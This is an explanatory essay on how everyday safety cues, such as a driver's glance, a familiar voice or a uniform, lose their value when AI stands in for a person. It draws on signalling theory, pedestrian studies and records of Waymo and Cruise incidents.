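# Everyday safety heuristics that fail when AI replaces a person

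## How everyday cues protect people, and how they fail when AI takes a person's place

Everyday safety heuristics are the quick rules by which people decide whether a stranger, a message or an approaching vehicle is safe. A pedestrian steps off the kerb once the driver has looked up. A parent agrees to send money because the voice on the phone is their daughter's. Someone deletes an email because it is full of spelling mistakes. People don't work out probabilities at these moments, and mostly they don't need to, because the rules work well when the driver, the caller and the writer are all people, with human limits and something to lose.

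Artificial intelligence (AI) now drives some cars, imitates particular voices and writes clean prose on request, so the signs people look for can appear without the person they used to indicate. They can also be missing when nothing is wrong. Whether a rule still helps depends on why it worked, and psychologists and economists had explained much of that long before AI could do these things.

### Why a rule that ignores information can work

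In psychology, a heuristic is a quick rule of thumb that gives a usable judgement. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient mental processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. They treat whether this leads to more mistakes as a question for experiment, because the assumptions behind a full calculation often fail in real life. The older view was that ignoring information must lead to more mistakes, which people accept to save effort.

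Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, wrote and tested one such rule, Take The Best, for judging which of two German cities has more people. The rule goes through the facts a person knows about the cities, starting with the most reliable kind, and stops at the first one that favours either city. If the first such fact is a soccer team in the top league, the rule picks the city with the team and ignores the remaining facts. The two researchers simulated 252,000 people with different amounts of knowledge and tested each of them on every pairing of Germany's 83 largest cities. Take The Best used less information than five methods that combine all the available facts, including multiple regression (a standard statistical technique), and was at least as accurate as any of them.

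The result shows that a person in a hurry can look at one good sign, ignore the rest and lose little accuracy. But guessing city sizes is very different from judging a stranger at the door, and the simulation included no deception.

These rules rely on signs called cues. Brunswik (1956), in *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, argued that people can never directly observe most of what they need to know, and judge it from cues of limited reliability. The Brunswik Society (2025) compares cues to a lens through which people judge what they cannot observe. A forecaster, for example, has to judge tomorrow's weather from today's temperature and rainfall.

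Brunswik distinguished a cue's ecological validity, meaning how well it tracks the world, from how heavily people rely on it. A well-adjusted creature should rely more heavily on more valid cues. People often don't, and he thought that reliance probably exceeded validity in many social stereotypes. When his judges estimated people's intelligence from 46 photographs, their estimates had a correlation of between zero and 0.1 with the measured values, which is almost useless. By contrast, when a researcher stopped a student at various points in her day and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, her estimates over 93 situations had a correlation of about 0.99 with the measured sizes. People have many visual cues to distance and can switch to another when one misleads them, but a voice on the telephone gives a listener much less to fall back on.

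Gigerenzer and Goldstein measured a cue's ecological validity as the share of cases in which it gives the right answer. When only one of two German cities has a top-league soccer team, that city is the larger one 87% of the time, so the soccer cue has a validity of 87%. This figure depends on conditions in Germany as well as on the rule. If the league began to sell places to the highest bidder, the figure would drop, but people who didn't know about the sale would go on picking the city with the team just as quickly.

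Take The Best has a second weakness, which comes from the same feature that makes it fast. The search ends at the first cue that settles the question, so weaker cues can't overturn the answer, however many there are. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that people who recognised only one of two city names picked that city in roughly 90% to 100% of cases, even after researchers had taught them facts that pointed the other way. Similarly, once a familiar voice on the phone has settled who is calling, people may hardly notice the strange number or the odd request.

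### How much a cue is worth

The strength of a cue is its likelihood ratio: how much more often the cue appears when a belief is true than when it is false. A ratio of 1 means that the cue tells nothing, and a ratio below 1 means that it counts against the belief. To use the ratio one also needs the prior odds, meaning the odds that the belief is true before the cue comes into it. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, gives the relation between them:

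posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a householder opens the door to someone claiming to be a gas inspector. As an illustration, assume that four out of five such callers are genuine, so the prior odds are 4 to 1, and that 95% of real inspectors wear the company uniform but only 5% of impostors do. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 5, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 76 to 1, so a householder who sees a uniform can be about 99% sure that the caller is genuine.

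If uniforms go on sale cheaply online and 90% of impostors wear one, the ratio falls to 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06. The odds that the caller is genuine are then 4.2 to 1, or about 81%, almost the same as before the householder considered the uniform. But the caller looks no different, and a householder who still gives the uniform its old weight will put the chance of fraud at one in 77, when it is really about one in five.

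Easier imitation can also lower the prior odds that a caller is genuine, because it is likely to attract more impostors. If impostors became as common as inspectors, those odds would be even, and the same uniform would leave the householder about 51% sure that the caller was an inspector.

The formula measures how useful a cue is to someone who relies on it, however they reason. It doesn't imply that people do the calculation in their heads, an idea Gigerenzer and Goldstein reject, partly because the calculation soon becomes unmanageable with several overlapping cues. The formula also applies to the soccer example. With no other information, each city in a pair is equally likely to be the larger, so 87 right answers for every 13 wrong ones give a likelihood ratio of about 6.7.

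### Why cues stay honest

The uniform example depends on the share of impostors who wear one, which was low because a convincing uniform took effort to get. *Job Market Signaling*, by the economist Michael Spence (1973), works out the general condition in a study of hiring. An employer cannot observe how productive applicants are but can see how much education they have. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and some are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, counting time and effort as well as money, and the more productive ones half as much.

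Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least an amount y of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant can take the wage of 1, or study and end up with 2 − y, so they won't study if y is greater than 1. A more productive applicant who studies ends up with 2 − y/2, which is better than 1 if y is less than 2. When y is between 1 and 2, only the more productive applicants study, so the employer can tell ability from education, even though education in this example doesn't make anyone better at the job.

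Suppose a new tool cuts the cost for less productive applicants to half a unit as well, so that both groups face the same cost. If the bar is below 2, everyone clears it, and if it is above 2, nobody tries, so the diploma can't separate the two groups at any level. Spence's condition is that the signal must cost less productive applicants more. When that condition fails, both groups invest alike and the employer can't use the signal to tell them apart.

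Spence used "signal" for things that applicants can change and "index" for things they cannot, such as their age. A person's voice used to be close to an index. A gifted mimic could come close to copying it, but a stranger phoning a family could not simply choose to sound like their son. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to produce synthetic speech in their voice, so a caller can now make that choice.

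Biologists have debated their own version of this argument for decades. In 1975 Amotz Zahavi proposed that features like the peacock's tail are trustworthy because they are a burden, a "handicap" that only a healthy bird can carry. *The Handicap Principle* (Penn and Számadó, 2019) argues that this idea should be abandoned because a burden on the honest signaller is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty. According to the paper, signals stay honest because bluffing leaves the signaller worse off than honesty would, which can be true even when honest signalling is no burden.

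*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) describes a laboratory game in which signals were most often honest when one signal cost low-quality senders much more than high-quality ones. In Budapest, 196 students played senders and receivers, and a computer secretly made each sender "high quality" or "low quality". The sender showed the receiver one of two symbols, and the receiver decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. Receivers won only by giving to high-quality senders and refusing the others, so low-quality senders had a reason to bluff. When the two symbols cost the same, 49% of signals were honest, about what chance would produce. When one symbol cost every sender 1,500 forints more than the other, 56% were honest. When that symbol cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more but high-quality senders only 200 more,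 71% were honest. It made no significant difference whether honest senders paid a little for their symbol, paid nothing or earned a little from it. Even in the best condition, receivers made the right decision only 58% of the time.

A gas inspector's uniform protects people because an impostor would have trouble getting one, even though a real inspector gets it free on the first day of work.

*How online misinformation works* (2025), a paper on why people refrain from lying, distinguishes the effort of producing a false signal from the penalties that can follow sending one. Ground squirrels and vervet monkeys ignore or shun individuals that keep giving unreliable signals, and the prospect of such treatment can keep a signal honest even when it is easy to produce. Many human signals work this way. Anyone can say "I promise to pay you back", but the promise is credible because a person who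 breaks it can lose friends or end up in court.

Generative AI makes text, images and speech cheaper to produce. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026), a paper on the fake job offers that draw workers into exploitation, describes signals that look costly to send but cost the sender nothing, and notes that generative AI makes these signals cheaper to produce and faster to spread. Job applications have also been affected. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026) cites an estimate by Cui and colleagues that the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool was introduced. Employers shifted their attention to work histories, which are harder to make up.

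The damage depends on how cheap the copy is. Cetemen and Ozdenoren model workers who can buy AI output and pass it off as their own. While that output has a meaningful price, employers in the model can tell workers apart, because abler workers submit more than the others are willing to pay for. As the price approaches zero, no worker finds it worthwhile to stand out. A cue can therefore keep working after the first good forgeries appear and fail later, when forgeries become almost free.

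### Four ways a cue fails

Forgery is the most familiar way for AI to make a cue unreliable, but cues sometimes fail even when nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

A copied cue is one that an impostor can now produce easily. A fraudster with a recording of a young man's voice can ring his grandmother and sound like him. Genuine callers sound as they always did, but many more impostors now sound like them, so the likelihood ratio moves towards 1, as it did with the uniform.

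A cue is absent when no person is there to give it. A pedestrian who waits for the driver's glance before crossing will not get one if nobody is in the driver's seat, and must find another basis for deciding when to cross, or decide without any.

A disconnected cue is a genuine signal from a person who is not in control. For example, someone in the driver's seat of a self-driving car may look at a pedestrian and smile while software decides whether the car stops. If the person has no influence over the braking, the smile is as likely before a stop as before a collision, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

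The fourth failure is the missing motive, where a cue that used to imply fear, care or accountability comes from an AI system that has none of these. A friend who stays on the phone past midnight is giving up sleep, which is good evidence that the friend cares. Nobody loses sleep when a chatbot replies at the same hour. Even a user who knows it is a chatbot may take its patience as a sign of care, as they would with a friend.

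Getting better at spotting fakes would help the grandmother, but not the pedestrian, who has not encountered a fake, or the person talking to the chatbot, who already knows it is a chatbot.

In each of these cases, people can feel safe when they are in danger or be alarmed when they are safe. The copied uniform causes the first mistake. The second would happen if the gas company stopped issuing uniforms and its inspectors started to arrive in ordinary clothes. Under the old numbers, only 5% of real inspectors and 95% of impostors came without a uniform, so a caller in a plain jacket had about a 17% chance of being genuine. Under the new arrangement, all the real inspectors come without a uniform, along with the same 95% of impostors, and the chance is about 81%. A householder who still uses the old rule turns away an honest inspector and may leave a gas leak undetected. An empty driver's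 seat can also cause needless alarm, because it looks like an emergency even when the car is braking normally. So can a person in the seat who is reading a newspaper while the software slows the car.

General suspicion only swaps one mistake for the other. A householder who refuses every caller because uniforms are cheap turns away four real inspectors for each impostor. Software that tries to detect AI-written text has the same problem. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite work by Jabarian and Imas showing that such detectors trade false accusations against missed cases. Reducing both errors together requires a cue with a better likelihood ratio than the old one now has. The householder might, for example, call the gas company on the number printed on the bill and ask whether it has sent anyone.

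## "The driver sees me": what people on foot read from a car and its driver

A pedestrian decides whether to cross within a few seconds, based on how far away the car is, how fast it is coming, whether it is slowing, and whether the driver has noticed them. With a driverless car, only the last of these cues is missing. How much this matters depends on how much people ever learned from looking at the driver, which researchers disagree about.

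### From the kerb to the road

Away from traffic lights, people on foot have to judge whether they have time to cross before a car arrives. A car doing 25 mph covers about 11 metres a second, so it needs 2.7 seconds to arrive from 30 metres away. An adult takes roughly as long to walk across one lane. To cross ahead of a car that isn't braking, a pedestrian therefore has to leave the kerb while it is well over 30 metres away. People judge this by eye, and researchers at Coventry University (2025) found that 281 participants also considered the slope of the road, the weather and the type of vehicle.

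If the gap is too short, the pedestrian waits for a sign that the car will give way, usually that it is slowing down. Many people also look for the driver's face. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the routine the researchers expected at a crossing. The pedestrian and the car approach, the pedestrian looks at the driver, and the driver looks back and shows whether they will give way. Then one waits while the other goes. The researchers expected a driverless car to break this routine at the exchange of looks.

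People keep judging the traffic after they step into the road. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) analysed 137 people crossing in front of automated vehicles in Boston and Singapore. They tended to speed up when a car ahead of them was closing in, and to slow down when the threat came from behind. Using movement alone, the study's model correctly predicted whether someone was about to speed up or slow down 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers had no record of where people were looking, which they name as one possible reason for the misses.

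American safety advice emphasizes eye contact with drivers. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Safety Tips for Pedestrians* says, "Make eye contact with drivers, don't just look at the vehicle." In 2020 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, advised on its *Pedestrian Safety* page, "Make eye contact with drivers as they approach to make sure you are seen." NHTSA's current advice, in *Everyone Is a Pedestrian*, is more guarded, recommending eye contact "when possible" and adding that people should wait for the car to stop completely.

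### Whether anyone can see the driver

In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) tested whether a pedestrian could follow this advice. They photographed a car from adult eye level at six distances between 5 and 30 metres, in nine kinds of light from full sun to night. The driver looked ahead in some pictures and at the camera in others, and some pictures showed an empty driver's seat. They asked 180 people online whether a driver was visible, and another 180 whether they could see where the driver was looking.

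People on foot mostly couldn't see the driver or the driver's eyes. They answered "I can't see" in 71% of trials about the driver's presence and 87% of trials about the driver's eyes. At 30 metres, over 90% of people couldn't tell whether the car had a driver. At 15 metres, 91% of answers about gaze were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres, about 60% of people couldn't read the driver's gaze. Those who did give an answer about gaze chose between two options and were right only 60% of the time.

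The participants had expected to do much better. Beforehand, 66% said they try to make eye contact with drivers when they cross, and 79% believed pedestrians can see through a windscreen well enough to do so. After looking at twelve pictures, only 53% still believed it. The researchers suspect that people look towards the windscreen, see the car slow down, and conclude that it slowed because they looked.

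The researchers conclude that people decide to cross based on the car's motion alone. They estimate that at 25 mph, more than 99% of pedestrians would have started to cross before they could see the driver or the driver's eyes.

That estimate applies to a car that keeps its speed, but the paper is about cars that slow down for a pedestrian. At 5 mph a car takes four and a half seconds to cover 10 metres, which leaves time to look at the driver. Doubt about who goes first also tends to arise at these low speeds. The experiment used still photographs on a computer screen, which leave out nods and waves. It therefore rules out eye contact as the basis for stepping into a gap in moving traffic, but not for crossing in front of a car that has nearly stopped, where a minority of people could read the driver's gaze.

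Dey and Terken (2017) reached a similar view in *Pedestrian interaction with vehicles* after coding videos of pedestrians and drivers in busy traffic. They concluded that eye contact plays no major role, that explicit signals are "rare to non-existent", and that people go mainly by how vehicles move.

Onkhar, Bazilinskyy and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety*, dispute the idea that eye contact is unnecessary. In an online study, 1,835 people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. The videos varied in whether the car yielded, and in whether and when the driver made eye contact. People held the key 50% of the time with eye contact and 31% without it. Starting or ending eye contact had more effect than constant eye contact or none. The car's motion mattered more than the driver's eye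 contact.

Dey and Terken watched people in traffic, where they often can't see the driver through the glass, while Onkhar and colleagues measured how a driver's look affects people who can see it. The look had a considerable effect, but the rise from 31% to 50% was in feeling safe. A pedestrian who feels safer because the driver glanced up is in more danger if the driver then keeps going.

Eye contact can also influence the driver. AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish looking in order to see from looking in order to signal, and they cite a field experiment on signalling by Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier. Drivers in that experiment were more likely to stop for a pedestrian who met their eyes than for one who gazed over their heads. Glare on a windscreen hides the driver from the pedestrian much more than the other way round, so a stare can influence a driver whose face the pedestrian can't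 make out. People thought of eye contact as a way to check on the driver, but it probably also pressed the driver to stop.

### When the seat is empty

Before driverless cars were legal on Californian streets, Rothenbücher and colleagues tested how people on foot respond to a car that seems to have no driver. They hid the driver in a car-seat costume made of wire mesh and papier-mâché, and the driver steered by the bottom of the wheel so that the car looked empty. The car was a Volkswagen with dummy sensors and "Stanford Autonomous Car" stickers. In 2015, the team drove it up to people at a campus crosswalk and a traffic circle and filmed 67 encounters.

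Of the 30 people who agreed to an interview, 24 (80%) had noticed that the car seemed to have no driver, and 26 thought it was driving itself, but they still crossed. Only two of the 67 pedestrians clearly avoided walking in front of the car, both on a day when the hidden driver followed instructions to stop late and then start forward again as people began to cross. On that day people slowed, paused and looked for a driver. The researchers attributed the general calm to practice, since people already cross at night and at other times when they can't see who is driving.

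The study had no comparison group of pedestrians who met the same car with a visible driver. It took place in Silicon Valley, where people were more likely to be pleased than alarmed by a car covered in sensors, and pedestrians had the right of way at the crosswalk. Even so, the study shows that people who had just discovered that the driver was missing could get by on the car's movement, as long as that movement made sense.

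People are more cautious when asked beforehand what they would do. AlAdawy and colleagues describe an experiment by Lundgren and others in which many pedestrians said they would not cross in front of a driverless car, because nothing confirmed that it had detected them. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), a survey of 153 people, 41% said they would wait for a driverless car to stop before crossing, and 22% said they would wait for it to slow. Another 22% would cross once they were sure it had detected them, although it is hard to see how they would know without a driver or an external display.

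Surveys disagree about whether a driverless car makes people more careful. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a paper on pedestrians and automated trucks, summarises an Australian survey by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) found the opposite in two of its three scenarios.

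Recordings of real traffic are more informative. *Comparative Conflict Analysis between Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles with Pedestrians* (Avignone, Bassani and colleagues, 2026) uses video of a crossing without signals near a hospital in an Italian city, on a route used by automated shuttles. The shuttles gave way in all 33 of their encounters with pedestrians, while human drivers failed to give way in 20% of 135. Pedestrians stopped for more than a second in 12% of the shuttle encounters and 24% of the others, so there is no sign here that the missing driver made people hesitate. The shuttle sample is small, though. The 12% is only four encounters, and a perfect record over 33 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%.

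People also learn what to expect from cars. In *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), 33 people crossed and recrossed a road in a Chinese robotaxi zone for 20 minutes. Their trust in automated cars rose, especially among those who felt most at ease crossing in front of the cars. People with careless habits, such as crossing without checking the traffic, reported more trust than careful ones. The researchers suggest that the cars had always made up for careless walkers' mistakes, while careful walkers saw less of this because they tended to hang back. By the end, participants may have been replacing "the driver sees me" with "these cars stop". That rule is reasonable on a road where every car stopped, but the participants had no chance to learn when it fails.

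This heuristic is weakest when a pedestrian has to judge what a stop means. When a human driver brakes for no other visible reason, a pedestrian can usually assume that the driver is giving way. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) describes what earlier research called the "halting problem", in which self-driving cars often stop for no evident reason, so other road users can't tell whether the car is yielding. Some of the cars then moved off just as the other road user did. A stop is still a good sign, but it is weaker evidence of yielding if cars also stop for reasons unrelated to the person at the kerb.

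Self-driving cars have the same difficulty with each other. *无人驾驶名场面* (2026), an October article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a video of three robotaxis from rival companies, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, stuck head-on in a narrow street in Austin, Texas. The Waymo kept inching forward, and the Tesla repeatedly reversed and came back. Human drivers would have settled it with a look or a wave. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, so a pedestrian looking for the driver won't even find a driver's seat.

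A pedestrian also can't make a driverless car stop by staring at it. This can still matter, although Rothenbücher and colleagues thought it no longer did, because an algorithm has no moods and doesn't need "the look". Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (2024) reports that a Washington Post columnist counted more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk, and that the company told him its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will really cross. Pedestrians can still influence such a car by how they stand and move, but they don't know which movements count.

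### When the person in the seat isn't driving

A person in the driver's seat of an automated car is harder to interpret than an empty seat, which at least shows that there is no driver. Some automated cars drive themselves while the person in that seat reads, works or idly watches the street, so the person's glance has no bearing on what the car will do. Rothenbücher and colleagues warned that pedestrians could mistake such a person for the driver and be reassured or alarmed without reason.

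*Crossing the street in front of an autonomous vehicle* (2022) reports three experiments in France with 462 pedestrians, 279 cyclists and 202 kick-scooter users. Participants imagined a car approaching a crosswalk in four versions: a person driving an ordinary car, a person driving an automated car manually, a person who was not driving but was watching the road, and a person who was neither driving nor watching. They rated how often they would seek eye contact to show that they wanted to cross, and how often they would check for it before deciding to go.

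Pedestrians sought eye contact most with people who were driving, less with a passenger watching the road, and least with a passenger who wasn't looking. Cyclists and scooter users were also less interested in eye contact with a passenger who wasn't looking. But when deciding whether to cross, only cyclists aged 46 to 80 reported relying significantly less on a passenger watching the road than on a driver. Younger cyclists reported relying on both about equally, even though the passenger wasn't controlling the car.

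The problem is probably worse on the street, because the questionnaire told people who was driving. Respondents were also only reporting what they thought they would do, and AlAdawy's participants had been badly wrong about their own eye contact.

A made-up example shows how mixing self-driving cars with ordinary ones can weaken the cue. Suppose ordinary drivers look at the pedestrian 80% of the time when they are going to stop and 20% of the time when they aren't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose half the cars drive themselves, stop as often as the others, and have people in the driver's seat who look at the pedestrian half the time whatever the car does. Across all the cars, a look now comes before 65% of stops and 35% of failures to stop, so the ratio drops to about 1.9. The look is the same in both kinds of car, so a pedestrian who can't tell them apart can't know which looks to discount.

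The false alarm has already appeared in experiments. The French paper describes work by Lagström and Lundgren, whose participants were less willing to cross when the person at the wheel was on the phone or reading a newspaper, and found the newspaper more distressing. They would be right to hold back from an ordinary car, but when a car drives itself, they can't tell whether it will brake from the fact that the person at the wheel is reading.

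There is little field evidence on this. In the study by Chang and colleagues, a safety driver sat in the front of the test car throughout and never intervened, but the researchers had told participants that the car drove itself. The results therefore can't show whether participants would otherwise have assumed that this person was driving.

### Whom the glance protected

Human drivers gave way 80% of the time at the Italian crossing, so a pedestrian could have put the odds of a car giving way at 4 to 1 before looking at the driver. AlAdawy's participants were right about the driver's gaze 60% of the time when they gave an answer, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Even if every driver who looked also stopped, judging that the driver was looking would raise the odds only to 6 to 1, or from 80% to about 86%. This is a rough average over all distances, and a clear nod from a driver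 a few metres away is surely stronger evidence. But most of the protection in NHTSA's advice comes from waiting for the car to stop, which people can still do when nobody is driving.

The glance was most useful to a sighted adult in good light, facing a car that had almost stopped. *Crossing differently*, a study of autistic pedestrians, cites research suggesting that they may depend less on drivers' social signals even when a human is driving.

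Children are taught the strictest version of the rule. NHTSA says that those under 10 should not cross alone, and its tips for children include "If you can't see the driver, the driver can't see you". It tells them to wait until they can make eye contact and the driver has stopped. That is good advice beside a parked lorry, but a child who follows it in front of an empty robotaxi will stand at the kerb for as long as the car is there. It is more dangerous when a child who has learned to look for a face sees someone smiling in the driver's seat of a car that is driving itself. AlAdawy's team set their camera at about 165 centimetres, so even their discouraging figures describe what an adult would see.

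Blind pedestrians never had this cue. They could benefit only from a driver seeing their white cane and deciding to wait. Whether a driverless car waits depends on what its software recognises and how it responds.

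## How driverless cars have behaved around people on foot

The habit of checking the driver's face reflects a broader expectation that the car has noticed the pedestrian and will stop. In a driverless car, software has to do both, and the evidence that it does is the cars' record on the road. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the fullest public record. Its cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, but they have repeatedly broken rules that people on foot rely on, such as the rule that traffic stops for a school bus.

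### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 93% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

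The actual counts are small. If 55 fewer crashes is a 95% reduction, about 58 were expected and about three happened. For pedestrian injuries, the company reports seven crashes, compared with 93 expected.

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets, not freeways. Some neighbourhoods are more dangerous than others, so Waymo weights the benchmark towards the areas where its cars drive most. A crash counts if it involved contact with a Waymo and hurt anyone, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

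Many people never report minor crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human figure for crashes causing injuries of any severity, assuming that 32% go unreported. This correction slightly favours Waymo. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer.

The benchmark includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its figures therefore don't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful driver. But pedestrians can't choose who is driving near them, so the average driver is a reasonable comparison for them.

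Quartz, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, lists several objections from outside analysts: severe crashes are rare, so the counts are small; the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance; and most of the data comes from Waymo or its partners. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes and it publishes the list of cases so that others can repeat the analysis, although the mileage is the company's own figure. The objection about mapped roads matters more, because a good record in Phoenix is poor evidence about a city Waymo hasn't mapped or about another company's cars.

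### How much three crashes can show

Three serious crashes is a small count, and chance alone could have produced one or six over the same distance. By the usual statistical method, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the 58 expected from human drivers, so chance can't explain Waymo's overall advantage.

The exact percentage is less certain. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026, just after the period the figures cover, in which a car hit a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and then hit a Waymo. The pedestrian was already seriously hurt, but Waymo's method uses the worst injury in the whole sequence, so the crash will probably raise the count from three to four. That would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

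Small counts are a bigger problem when the data is split up. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes over 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and equally dangerous driverless cars would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars haven't driven far enough to make one statistically meaningful. A breakdown for mornings outside schools would involve even smaller numbers.

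### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 in the morning, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and hurried into the road between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She had minor injuries.

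NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the SUV as double-parked, but the NTSB, using video, says it was waiting in the queue.

According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's fast reaction spared her a much worse collision.

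That comparison concerns the moments after the girl appeared. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough beforehand, since it was drop-off time near a school, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Waymo's figures suggest that the approach speed mattered a great deal. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so braking that cuts 17 mph to 6 mph would, over the same distance, stop a car that started at just under 16 mph (the square root of 17² − 6²). On this rough estimate, a car doing 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her.

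A Waymo car was in a collision near Grant Elementary about 40 feet after it passed from a 15-mph zone into a 25-mph zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, but that doesn't follow from the published figures, because a car can go from 15 to 17 mph within 40 feet by accelerating gently. Still, a driver who knows what school mornings are like might have stayed slow past the queue whatever the sign said, and parents and children tend to count on drivers doing so.

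### What happens after an impact

People also assume that a driver who has hit someone will stop and look. The best-known case in which this assumption failed involved Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after most minor collisions, but the software failed to distinguish this one from them. The engineering firm Exponent, working for Cruise's lawyers, concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

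California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

In Santa Monica, the Waymo stopped almost immediately. A remote worker in Novi, Michigan, called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived. NHTSA is reviewing this response too.

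### Cars that passed stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm when children get on or off, and drivers must stop. A child who crosses in front of the bus trusts everyone on the road to know the rule. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while students were getting off. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how many miles Waymo's cars were covering.

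By 24 November, Austin's school district had started collecting cases from cameras on its buses. That day, NHTSA asked Waymo about 19 of them and about the district's request that Waymo keep its cars off the road when students travel to and from school (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). In one case, a Waymo drove past while a student was still in the road (NPR, 2025).

Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 cars in December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road, even though it should have kept waiting.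 Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), believed that its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district reported further violations and had counted 23 by January, according to Education Week (2026). Schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025. If the first Atlanta violation was in May, it came months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

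One of the January cases had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. It would have done better without human help. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so a child there would have been wrong to trust the human drivers as well.

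On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new query into whether Waymo's fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

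The fix didn't end the violations, but it may have made them rarer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and much more time has passed since, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate dropped. NHTSA has not published the total. Waymo's statement about citations is also only partly reassuring, because a car can pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a ticket.

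### Hand signals from police

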